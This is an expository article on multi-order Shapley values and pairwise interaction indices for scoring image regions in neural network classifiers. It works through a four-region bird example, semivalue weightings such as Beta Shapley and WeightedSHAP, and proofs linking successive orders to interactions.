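# Multi-order Shapley values: separating low-order from high-order interactions between image regions

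## What is a Shapley value, and how is it applied to regions of an image?

A Shapley value measures how much one participant adds to the result of a group. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. Neural network researchers use it to score the parts of an input. For an image classifier, a network that assigns images to classes such as "bird" or "bicycle", the Shapley value of a region measures how much that region raises or lowers the network's output for one class. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined multi-order Shapley values for neural networks in *Technical Note*. These values split a region's score according to how many other regions are visible.

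Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates it with a market in which each trader holds one right or one left glove, a pair is worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one right-glove holder and two left-glove holders, the Shapley value divides the dollar by crediting each trader with the average amount he adds when the three arrive in random order. The right-glove holder adds a dollar unless he arrives first, so his value is two thirds of a dollar. Each left-glove holder adds a dollar only when he arrives second, directly after the right-glove holder. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so his value is one sixth of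 a dollar.

### The image as a game

A game of this kind needs only a set of players and a rule that gives every group of players a number. For an image, the players are its regions, usually the cells of a grid laid over it. The image has n regions, and N is the set of all of them. For example, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) used a 16 × 16 grid in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. Single pixels could also be the players in principle, but the number of groups grows very fast with the number of players. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found the amount of computation at pixel level intolerable in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, so they used grid cells as well.

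The rule sets v(S) to the trained network's output when only the regions in a set S are visible. The pixels of all other regions are overwritten with a baseline value, such as zero or an average colour, and the choice of baseline affects the results. The network's parameters and the positions of the visible regions don't change. The output is v(N) when every region is visible and v(∅) when every region is hidden, where ∅ is the empty set.

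A classifier has one output for each class, but the game requires a single number, so the experimenter has to choose a class and a scale. Ren and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of one class, either the correct one or the wrong one that the network chose after an adversarial attack (a small change to the pixels designed to cause a mistake). *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used the raw score of the correct class before the softmax, the final step that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.

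A region's effect can look similar or very different on these scales. Suppose that uncovering one region raises the probability of "bird" from 0.001 to 0.01. With natural logarithms, the log-probability and the log-odds both rise by about 2.3. If the region instead raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds rise by about 2.4, but the log-probability rises by less than 0.1 because it can't exceed zero and is already close to it. A region uncovered when the network is already confident will therefore look far less important in log-probability than in log-odds. The raw score differs from both because a region that raises the scores of all classes equally changes the raw score but not the probabilities. Any statement about a region's effect therefore applies only to a particular image, network, class and scale.

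### A four-region example

A small invented game makes the definitions easy to check by hand. An image of a bird has four regions: the eye E, the beak B, the wing W and some grass G. Each letter equals 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the output is

v = E + 3·E·B + 6·E·B·W.

The eye alone gives an output of 1. Adding the beak switches on the product E·B, which adds 3 and brings the output to 4. Adding the wing switches on the last term, which adds 6 and brings the output to 10. The grass isn't in the formula, so v(N) is also 10. With no regions present, v(∅) is 0. Because we know the formula, we can compare every score with the function it is meant to summarise. In practice, grid cells won't line up so neatly with the parts of a bird, and nobody knows a real network's formula in this form.

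The basic quantity is the *marginal contribution* of a region i, v(S∪{i}) − v(S): the change in output when region i joins a set S of regions that are already visible. S is then the *context*. With four regions the eye has eight possible contexts:

| Other regions visible (S) | v(S) | v(S∪{E}) | Marginal contribution of the eye | Weight in the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
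| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/12 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| B, W | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/12 |
| B, G | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/12 |
| W, G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| B, W, G | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/4 |

The second column is zero throughout because every term of the formula contains E.

The Shapley value φ(i) is the weighted average of the marginal contributions:

φ(i) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

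The sum runs over all contexts S that leave out region i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and the exclamation mark denotes the factorial (4! = 4·3·2·1 = 24). For the eye, the sum is 1/4 + (4 + 1 + 1)/12 + (10 + 4 + 1)/12 + 10/4 = 4.5.

The weights come from random arrival, as with the glove traders. Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is a group of players. We can uncover the four regions one at a time in 24 equally likely orders. The eye comes first in six of them and last in another six, so the first and last rows of the table each have a weight of 6/24. It comes directly after the beak, with the wing and grass still to follow, in only two orders, and each of the other middle rows also corresponds to two. In general, the factor |S|! counts the orders in which the regions of S can arrive before region i,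 and (n − |S| − 1)! counts the orders in which the rest can arrive after it. The network processes each masked image separately, so the order is only a way of choosing which contexts to average and how heavily to weight them.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) write the same weight as 1 divided by the product of n and the number of contexts of size |S| in *shapiq*, a paper on a software package for such calculations. This form shows that every context size counts equally. The Shapley value is the expected marginal contribution if one first picks a size at random from 0 to n − 1 and then picks a random context of that size.

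The Banzhaf value, which Muschalik and colleagues present alongside the Shapley value, gives every context the same weight. For the eye, it is 32/8 = 4. The difference between the two measures matters more on a real grid. A cell in a 16 × 16 grid has 255 others, and about 95% of the possible contexts contain between 112 and 143 of them, because there are many more ways to choose about half the cells than to choose a few or nearly all. The Banzhaf value would therefore describe the region's effect almost entirely in half-covered images. The Shapley value gives each context size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly complete images also count. As a result, a single context at either extreme can have a very large weight. On that grid, the context with all 255 other cells visible has a weight of 1/256, as much as all the contexts with 127 visible cells combined.

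### The properties that single it out

The usual case for the Shapley value rests on four properties, or axioms, that one might want from any fair division.

*Linearity* means that if one output is the sum of two others, a region's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two, and that multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant. *Symmetry* means that two regions have the same value if they make the same marginal contribution in every context that contains neither of them. The *null-player property* means that a region that never changes the output, such as the grass here, has a value of zero. *Efficiency* means that the values of all regions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output for the whole image minus the output for the fully hidden one.

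Efficiency follows from averaging over random orders. If the regions of the bird image appear in the order grass, beak, eye, wing, the output goes 0, 0, 4, 10, and the increments are 0, 0, 4 and 6. The increments can differ in another order, but they always add up to the total change from v(∅) to v(N), so their averages do too. Banzhaf values don't always add up to this total. For these four regions they are 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, which leaves 1.5 of the 10 units unassigned.

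Papers on neural networks often state the null-player property in a broader form. Ren and colleagues consider a region that doesn't interact with any other and so adds the same amount in every context. Its Shapley value is that amount, v({i}) − v(∅). They write the condition for such a region as v(S∪{i}) = v(S) + v({i}), but when S is empty, this holds only if v(∅) = 0. Game theorists commonly assume this because a group without members earns nothing, but a network still produces some output for a fully hidden image, and on a logarithmic scale that output is rarely zero. For a network, the condition should therefore be v(S∪{i}) = v(S) + v({i}) − v(∅).

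The Shapley value is the only way of scoring that has all four properties. The proof is in Shapley's 1953 paper, though the literature on neural networks tends to cite Weber (1988), *Probabilistic values for games*, which examines how far each axiom narrows the choice. The bird example shows why only one choice remains. Linearity lets us score the three terms of the formula separately. The term E involves only the eye, so the eye gets the whole 1. The term 3·E·B needs both eye and beak, which play identical parts in it, so by symmetry they get 1.5 each. Wing and grass don't affect this term, so they get nothing. In the same way, the term 6·E·B·W gives 2 each to eye, beak and wing. The eye therefore has 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5, the beak 3.5, the wing 2 and the grass 0, for a total of 10. Since any v(S) can be written as a constant plus a sum of such products, the same argument fixes the values for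 every network and every image.

That result is stronger as a claim about fair division than as one about explanation, because someone who wants to know how a network arrives at its output may not want to divide that output into n shares. In the example, the 6 units appear only when the eye, beak and wing are all visible, so splitting them equally between the three regions is a convention for sharing out a joint effect.

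### The same scores from a different network

A second network outputs v = 4.5·E + 3.5·B + 2·W for the same image. With everything visible it also gives 10, and its Shapley values are the same as the first network's: 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 0. In this second network, the eye adds 4.5 in all eight contexts, so hiding the beak or the wing doesn't change what the eye contributes. In the first network, the eye adds 1, 4 or 10 depending on the context, and 4.5 is only the average over the contexts.

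Muschalik and colleagues point out that the Shapley value does not reveal synergies or redundancies between players. They give the example of latitude and longitude, which each carry some information, but both are needed to give an exact location. The eye, beak and wing are related in a similar way in the first network. With two other regions visible, the eye can add 10, 4 or 1, depending on which two they are. The number of visible regions also matters, since the eye adds 1 when no others are visible and 10 when all of them are. Its Shapley value of 4.5 averages over all these cases, so that figure alone does not show that the eye's effect depends on how much else is visible.

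## What does the Shapley value of order m measure, and how do the orders add up?

The Shapley value of order m is a region's average marginal contribution when exactly m other regions are visible:

φ^(m)(i) = [ 1 / C(n−1, m) ] · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}, |S| = m} [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

C(n−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the other n−1 regions, so every context of size m has the same weight. The order m runs from 0, where region i is added to a fully hidden image, to n−1, where all the other regions are already visible.

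In the bird example, averaging the eye's marginal contributions within each context size gives 1 at order 0, (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2 at order 1, (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5 at order 2 and 10 at order 3. The same calculation for the other regions gives this table:

| Order m | Eye | Beak | Wing | Grass | Sum over regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
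| 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The means are the ordinary Shapley values. The second network from the previous section, v = 4.5·E + 3.5·B + 2·W, has the same means, but the eye scores 4.5 at every order, the beak 3.5 and the wing 2. The scores at each order therefore distinguish the two networks, even though their Shapley values are identical.

The eye's value rises with the order because a larger context is more likely to include the beak and the wing. A context of m regions drawn at random from the other three includes the beak with probability m/3. The formula for v does not depend on the number of visible regions as such. The value of each order is still an average over very different contexts, because the order fixes only how many other regions are visible, not which ones they are or where they lie. For example, the eye's value of order 2 is 5, although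 the eye does not add 5 in any context.

### Two layers of averaging

The ordinary Shapley value is the plain average of the orders:

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} φ^(m)(i)

Each context of size m has a weight of 1/C(n−1, m) within its order, and each order has a weight of 1/n in the total. Multiplying these weights gives the Shapley weight from the previous section. For example, the eye has three contexts with one visible region, and each has a weight of 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12.

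If the regions arrive in random order, φ^(m)(i) is the average contribution of region i over the arrival orders in which exactly m other regions come before it. For example, the eye's value of order 2 is its average contribution over the six arrival orders in which the eye comes third.

In their technical note of October 2020, Zhang and colleagues called these quantities "Shapley values of different orders". They listed the properties of these values without proofs and used them as an intermediate step toward interactions between pairs of regions. Ren and colleagues introduced the name "multi-order Shapley value" in their NeurIPS 2021 paper and put the proofs in the supplement. Before either paper, game theorists had already studied families of values built by averaging a player's contributions separately for each group size.

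### The two ends of the scale

Orders 0 and n−1 each involve a single context. The value of order 0 is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of showing only region i. The value of order n−1 is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the effect of hiding only that region. The second quantity was already known as *leave-one-out* or *occlusion*. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, trace its use for explaining predictions to work by Zintgraf and colleagues in 2017, and they find an idea close to order 0 in a 2003 article by Guyon and Elisseeff. Ren and colleagues proved that a score Yang and colleagues had used to detect adversarial images is also the value of order n−1.

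The lowest and highest orders take little compute. On a 16 × 16 grid, the highest-order (leave-one-out) values of all 256 cells require one run of the network on the full image and one run with each cell hidden. Order 127 averages over about 3 × 10^75 contexts for each cell, so it has to be estimated from a sample.

Order 0 and leave-one-out can each mislead when used alone. In the bird example, leave-one-out gives the beak 9 of the 10 units, while order 0 gives it nothing because the beak has no effect without the eye. Redundant regions produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a different network outputs 10 whenever it detects an eye, and the bird's left and right eyes occupy two of the four regions, with the other two having no effect. Each eye then adds 10 if the other is hidden and 0 if the other is visible. Each eye's values from order 0 to order 3 are 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0, with a mean of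 5. Leave-one-out alone would suggest that neither eye matters, even though hiding both would reduce the output to 0.

### What holds at a single order

Three of the four Shapley axioms hold at each order separately. Linearity holds because φ^(m)(i) is a sum of outputs with fixed weights. The null-player property holds because the contributions of a region that never changes the output, like the grass, are all zero and so average to zero. Similarly, a region that adds the same amount in every context has that amount as its value at every order.

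Symmetry takes one more step to prove. Suppose regions i and j make the same marginal contribution in every context that contains neither. Ren and colleagues split the contexts of i into those with j and those without j. In a context without j, the two regions contribute equally by assumption. Each context of i that contains j corresponds to a context of j with i in place of j. The two cases have the same output before the last region is added and the same output after, so the contributions match. The averages over all contexts of size m are therefore equal.

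Efficiency does not hold within a single order. In the example, the four regions' values sum to 1 at order 0, 3 at order 1, 11 at order 2 and 25 at order 3, while the output to be divided among them is 10. The order-0 sum is too low because it leaves out everything that needs two or more regions. The order-3 sum is too high because hiding any one of the eye, beak and wing removes the 6 units that depend on all three, so those units are counted three times. The 3 units shared by eye and beak are counted twice, which gives 1 + 2·3 + 3·6 = 25. The mean of the four sums equals the output, 10.

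This works for any network. Let V(s) be the average output over all sets of exactly s visible regions, a quantity known as the random-masking curve. Adding up the values of one order over all regions gives

Σ_i φ^(m)(i) = n · [ V(m+1) − V(m) ]

This holds because, across all pairs of a region i and a context S of m other regions, every set of m+1 regions occurs equally often as S∪{i}, and every set of m regions occurs equally often as S. The average output is therefore V(m) before region i is added and V(m+1) after, so the order-m values of the n regions sum to n(V(m+1) − V(m)). For the bird, V(0) through V(4) are 0, 0.25, 1, 3.75 and 10, and multiplying the successive differences by four gives 1, 3, 11 and 25. When we add these sums over all orders and divide by n, the intermediate terms cancel and leave V(n) − V(0), which is v(N) − v(∅).

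The identity also means that the sums show how fast the average output changes, at each level of visibility, as more of the image becomes visible. In this network, most of the change comes when the last hidden region appears.

### Should every order count equally?

The Shapley value weights all orders equally, but once the orders are separate, they could be weighted in many other ways. The choice can change which region ranks as most important. Suppose the grass in the bird image added 3 units in every context, and so scored 3 at every order. It would rank first at order 0, ahead of the eye with 1, and last at order 3. In the ordinary Shapley value, it would rank third, behind the eye and the beak.

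Game theorists have a name for the values that other weights produce. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, define a *semivalue* by keeping linearity and symmetry and adding two requirements. A player who never lowers the result can't have a negative value, and if the result is just a sum of separate amounts, one from each player, each player's value is the amount that player brings. For a fixed set of regions, these requirements leave weighted averages of the orders:

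ψ(i) = Σ_{m=0}^{n−1} w_m · φ^(m)(i), with w_m ≥ 0 and Σ_m w_m = 1

Symmetry makes the weight depend only on the size of the context. Weber's probabilistic values form a wider family without that restriction. *Some properties for probabilistic and multinomial (probabilistic) values* describes each value as a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, so two players may have different weights for contexts of the same size.

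A semivalue averages a region's contribution over random maskings of the image. For each masking, we choose a visibility rate t between 0 and 1 and uncover each of the other regions independently with probability t. If all values of t are equally likely, so are all context sizes, and the average is the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, the average is the Banzhaf value, which gives the orders binomial weights. For four regions, these are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

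Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, draw t from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. In their notation, Beta(α, β) has a mean visibility rate of β/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value, Beta(4, 1) favours small contexts and Beta(1, 4) favours large ones. Applied to the original bird image, these choices give:

| Weighting | Weights on orders 0, 1, 2, 3 | Eye | Beak | Wing | Total |
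|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 20/35, 10/35, 4/35, 1/35 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1, 1) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 1/35, 4/35, 10/35, 20/35 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4 | 17.8 |

Only the Shapley row adds up to 10. Dragan writes in *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues* that the Shapley value is well known to be the only efficient semivalue, and the random-masking curve gives a short proof. V(1) has a plus sign in the sum over regions at order 0 and a minus sign in the sum at order 1, so its coefficient in the weighted total is n·(w_0 − w_1). Efficiency requires the total to be V(n) − V(0) whatever the value of V(1), so w_0 must equal w_1. The same argument applied to V(2), V(3) and so on shows that all the weights are equal.

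Whether that loss matters depends on the purpose. Efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division, as Neyman, Dubey and Weber acknowledged in an early version of their paper. Kwon and Zou point out that someone who only wants to rank players doesn't need it, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number changes their sum but not their order. That is right for a ranking within one image, but someone who wants to divide a change in the output into parts that add up to the whole still needs efficiency. Rescaling each image's values to the correct total would restore the sum, but the scaling factor would depend on the output, so linearity would fail.

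#### Small contexts for valuing training data

Kwon and Zou developed Beta Shapley for a different kind of game, in which the players are training examples and the output of a group is the performance of a model trained on that group alone. One more example makes little difference to a model that already has many, so contributions at high orders tend to be small. They are also noisy. Kwon and Zou show that, for groups that aren't too large, the variance of the average contribution grows with the square of the group size. In an experiment with 200 training examples, a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled, the contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples differed clearly in small groups but overlapped in groups of more than about 150.

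They then tested how well different weightings find the mislabelled examples on 15 datasets. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Weighting of group sizes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| One other example only (order 1) | 0.442 |
| Beta(16, 1), strong preference for small groups | 0.458 |
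| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 |
| Shapley | 0.411 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 |
| Beta(1, 16), strong preference for large groups | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out (order n−1) | 0.178 |

Small groups were clearly more useful here, but order 1 alone did slightly worse than Beta(16, 1) because models often fail to train properly on so few examples. When the researchers used the values to choose a quarter of the data for training, average accuracy was 75.7% with both Beta(16, 1) and Beta(4, 1), 74.9% with the Shapley value, 72.2% with random choice and 56.4% with leave-one-out. Equal weights did slightly better in one test, where the researchers removed the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset step by step. They attribute this to starting from the full dataset, where contributions to large groups matter more.

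The reason for preferring small groups applies only to training data. The last region of an image to be revealed can change the output more than any earlier one, as the wing does when the eye and beak are already visible.

#### Fitted weights for explaining predictions

In *WeightedSHAP*, the same two researchers studied how to explain individual predictions and found that large contexts were often more informative. Here, the players are the features of an input, such as the measurements in a row of a table. The value v(S) is the model's expected prediction given the visible features, minus its average prediction over all inputs, so hidden features are not set to a fixed baseline value.

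They judge a ranking by how quickly it recovers the full prediction. They reveal the features from the largest absolute value to the smallest and record at each step how far the expected prediction is from the actual one. The sum of these gaps is the *area under the prediction recovery error curve* (AUP), and a lower AUP is better.

Equal weights can fail this test even with two features. One model Kwon and Zou study predicts 1.5·x₁ + x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect 2.1, an error of 2.6, while someone who knows only x₂ would expect −3.8, an error of 3.3, so x₁ is the better feature to reveal first. But the Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, so ranking by absolute value puts x₂ first.

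Leave-one-out gets this case right, with 3.3 for x₁ and −2.6 for x₂. But it always passes this test when there are only two features, because the error that remains after revealing one feature is exactly the leave-one-out effect of the other. The criterion therefore favors the highest order by construction, and the two-feature case shows only that equal weights are a poor choice if one has already adopted that criterion.

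With 100 features, the preference is no longer automatic at every step, and leave-one-out still did better than equal weights in a simulation with a linear model. It was also the hardest order to estimate accurately. Kwon and Zou therefore proposed to try several sets of weights and keep the one with the lowest AUP. For features with a correlation of 0.6, they report:

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
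|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Fitting the weights halved the AUP but gave a larger estimation error than equal weights. In the experiments on real data, equal weights were among the 13 candidates, so the chosen weights could not have a higher AUP than equal weights on the predictions used to choose them.

The comparisons on other measures are therefore more informative. Kwon and Zou trained gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, on four regression and four classification datasets, and measured how accurately the highest-ranked features alone predicted the true answers. On a dataset about aerofoils, ten features ranked by WeightedSHAP gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking did not reach with any number of features. On a fraud dataset, 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995,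 where 1 means that the model ranks every fraudulent case above every legitimate one, and the Shapley ranking stayed below 0.995 throughout. The researchers had tripled the number of features in the real datasets by adding artificial ones that were correlated with the originals but had no direct link to the answer, and a good ranking can make a large difference in that setting.

Kwon and Zou also applied WeightedSHAP to a network that recognises handwritten digits. In one image of a nine, WeightedSHAP marked the final stroke that distinguishes it from a zero, but the Shapley value did not. They selected these images because the two methods differed strongly on them, so the images show that the methods can differ but not how often this happens.

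The two lines of work recommend small groups for training data and often large ones for features, but each recommendation depends on a task and a measure of success. Kwon and Zou note that researchers have not agreed on a measure for judging such explanations. Without an agreed measure, there is no general reason to prefer another set of weights for image regions. A researcher can instead report the values for each order separately, which keeps information that any weighted average would lose.

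## Why is the step from one order to the next an interaction effect?

In the bird example, the eye's values at orders 0 to 3 are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the steps are 1, 3 and 5. Each step is the difference between what the eye adds in contexts of one size and what it adds when one more region is visible. If the extra region changes the eye's contribution, the two regions interact. The step from order m to order m+1 is exactly this change, averaged over all possible extra regions and all contexts of size m.

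### The interaction between two regions

The interaction between regions i and j in a context S is the difference that j makes to the marginal contribution of i:

Δv(i,j,S) = [ v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}) ] − [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is what region i adds when j is visible, and the second is what it adds when j is hidden. With nothing else visible, the bird's eye adds 4 if the beak is visible and 1 if it is hidden, so their interaction is 3. With the wing also visible, the eye adds 10 with the beak and 1 without it, so the interaction is 9. Expanded, the formula is v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S), which stays the same if i and j are swapped, so the eye and the beak change each other's contributions by the same amount.

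In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens argued in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* that game theory needed a measure of interaction because a player's value alone doesn't show how players affect one another. They believed nobody in cooperative game theory had considered the idea before. However, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal trace the first interaction index for pairs to Owen in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, and report that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later.

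A positive interaction, like the one between eye and beak, means that the two regions together add more than the sum of what each adds without the other. An interaction of zero means that each region adds the same amount whether or not the other is visible. The network from the previous section that looks for an eye in an image with two eyes gives a negative interaction. If its output is rescaled so that v = 1 when either eye is visible and 0 otherwise, then in any context that contains neither eye, the interaction between the two eyes is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the first eye to appear adds 1 and the second adds nothing.

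A positive interaction means only that region j makes the contribution of region i higher, which includes making a negative contribution less negative. Fujimoto and colleagues describe positive interaction as complementarity and negative interaction as redundancy. These descriptions fit regions that raise the output, but many regions of an image lower it. Suppose two patches of a bicycle wheel each reduce the output for "bird" by 4 when shown alone, but together reduce it by only 5. The second patch adds little evidence against a bird, so the patches are largely redundant, yet their interaction is −5 + 4 + 4 = +3.

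The sign and size of an interaction also depend on the output scale. Suppose two regions each raise the log-odds of "bird" from 0 to 2 on their own and to 4 together, so they don't interact on this scale. The log-probability is −0.693 with both regions hidden, −0.127 with either one visible and −0.018 with both visible, which gives an interaction of −0.457. The negative value comes from the ceiling on log-probabilities described earlier. The interactions that Ren and colleagues measured in log-probability are therefore not directly comparable with those that Deng and colleagues measured in log-odds.

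### Averaging the interaction by context size

The interaction between eye and beak was 3 in one context and 9 in another. As with the Shapley values, we can average over all contexts of one size. The *interaction of order m* between i and j is

I^(m)(i,j) = [ 1 / C(n−2, m) ] · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}, |S| = m} Δv(i,j,S)

The order runs from 0, where no other region is visible, to n−2, where all the others are. For eye and beak at order 1, the context is either the wing, with an interaction of 9, or the grass, with an interaction of 3, so the average is 6. The full set for the bird is:

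| Pair | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Mean over orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye and beak | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Eye and wing | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Beak and wing | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Grass and any other region | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the *Shapley interaction index*, I(i,j), which gives each context size the same weight:

I(i,j) = [ 1 / (n−1) ] · Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} I^(m)(i,j)

Two other definitions give the same index. Ren and colleagues define it as the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always visible, minus its Shapley value in a game where j is always hidden. If the beak is always visible, the bird formula becomes 4·E + 6·E·W, and the eye's Shapley value is 4 + 3 = 7. If the beak is always hidden, only the term E remains and the eye's value is 1. The difference is 6, as in the table. Zhang and colleagues instead merge the two regions into a single player and subtract the value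 each region has when the other is absent. The merged eye and beak have a value of 7, the eye without the beak has 1, and the beak without the eye has 0, which again gives 6.

The index is one choice among many. Grabisch and Roubens considered interaction measures that are linear in the output, give zero for any player who adds the same amount in every context, and don't depend on how the players are labelled. They proved that any such measure for pairs is a weighted sum of Δv(i,j,S) over contexts, with weights that depend only on context size. Fujimoto and colleagues study the measures in this family whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and note that these generalise the semivalues from the previous section. I^(m) is also one of these measures, with all its weight on contexts of size m.

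The two extreme orders have only one context each. At order 0, the interaction compares two regions on an otherwise hidden image. At order n−2, it compares the full image with versions that lack i, j or both:

I^(n−2)(i,j) = v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N∖{i,j})

For the two redundant eyes, this interaction is −1, so it reveals the redundancy that leave-one-out misses.

### The proof for a single step

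Zhang and colleagues stated in 2020 that the step from one order to the next is an interaction effect, and Ren and colleagues published a proof the following year. The proof relies on the fact that a random context of m+1 regions is a random context of m regions plus one more random region.

Draw a set S of m regions from all regions other than i, with every such set equally likely. Then draw a region j at random from the n−1−m regions still left. The combined set S∪{j} has m+1 regions. Every set of that size is equally likely to come up, because any of its m+1 members could have been the last one drawn. We can therefore write the value of order m+1 as

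φ^(m+1)(i) = mean over S and j of [ v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}) ]

The value of order m uses the same sets S, but without j:

φ^(m)(i) = mean over S of [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

This bracket doesn't contain j, so averaging it over j as well leaves it unchanged. Both values are now averages over the same combinations of S and j, and we can subtract them term by term:

φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) = mean over S and j of Δv(i,j,S)

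All combinations of S and j are equally likely, so the order of drawing makes no difference. We can draw j first, from the n−1 regions other than i, and then draw S from the sets of m regions that contain neither i nor j. For a fixed j, the average over S is I^(m)(i,j) by definition. The result is

φ^(m+1)(i) − φ^(m)(i) = [ 1 / (n−1) ] · Σ_{j≠i} I^(m)(i,j)

For the eye's step from order 1 to order 2, there are six combinations:

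| Context S | Extra region j | Eye adds without j | Eye adds with j | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | Wing | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Beak | Grass | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wing | Beak | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Wing | Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | Beak | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Grass | Wing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The means of the third and fourth columns are the eye's values at orders 1 and 2, and the difference between these values is the mean interaction. The pair table gives the same result for all three steps. The eye's interactions with beak, wing and grass average (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 at order 0, (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3 at order 1, and (9 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5 at order 2.

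If regions arrive in random order, the step is the average change in a region's contribution when it swaps places with the region directly after it. The proof uses only averages and subtraction, so the identity holds for any function v, including the output of an untrained network, and is not by itself evidence of what networks learn.

### What the average over partners conceals

Because each step averages over all other regions, positive and negative interactions can cancel. Suppose a network's output for the four-region image were E + 3·E·B − 3·E·W, so that the beak raises the eye's contribution by 3 and the wing lowers it by 3. The eye's value would be 1 at every order, just as it would be if the output were E alone. Yet the eye would add 4 with only the beak visible and −2 with only the wing visible. A region can therefore interact with others even if its value is the same at every order.

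On a fine grid, the average also dilutes strong interactions. Suppose the two redundant eyes occupy two cells of a 16 × 16 grid and the other 254 cells have no effect. The interaction between the eyes is −1 at every order, but each step in an eye's value averages its interactions with all 255 possible partners, so the step is only −1/255. The value falls in a straight line from 1 at order 0 to 0 at order 255. This decline doesn't show whether one partner is responsible or many.

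A similar argument explains why pairwise interactions also change from one order to the next. Fujimoto and colleagues define the interaction among three players as the change in the interaction between two of them when the third appears. If we form the larger context by adding a random region k to a smaller one, the step from I^(m)(i,j) to I^(m+1)(i,j) is the average three-region interaction among i, j and k. In every context, the wing adds 6 to the interaction between eye and beak and the grass adds 0, so the average is 3 and the interaction rises from 3 to 6 to 9.

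### From single steps to the whole output

The value of order m is the value of order 0 plus all the steps in between. Replacing each step with its average interaction gives what Ren and colleagues call the accumulation property:

φ^(m)(i) = φ^(0)(i) + [ 1 / (n−1) ] · Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} I^(k)(i,j)

For the eye at order 3, this is 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 10. The beak's average interactions are also 1, 3 and 5, but it starts from 0, so its value is one unit below the eye's at every order. The sum over k stops at m−1, so a Shapley value of order m contains interactions only up to order m−1. Interactions of the highest order, n−2, therefore enter only the leave-one-out value.

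When m = n−1, the formula includes every interaction order once. Since the Shapley interaction index is the average of those n−1 orders, the formula simplifies to

φ^(n−1)(i) − φ^(0)(i) = Σ_{j≠i} I(i,j)

The gap between a region's leave-one-out value and its effect when shown alone is thus the sum of its Shapley interaction indices with all the other regions. For the eye, the gap is 10 − 1 = 9 and the indices are 6, 3 and 0. Calculating the gap takes only four outputs: those for the full image, the fully hidden image, the image without region i and the image with only region i. The gap shows whether a region's interactions are positive or negative on balance, but large interactions of opposite sign can again cancel.

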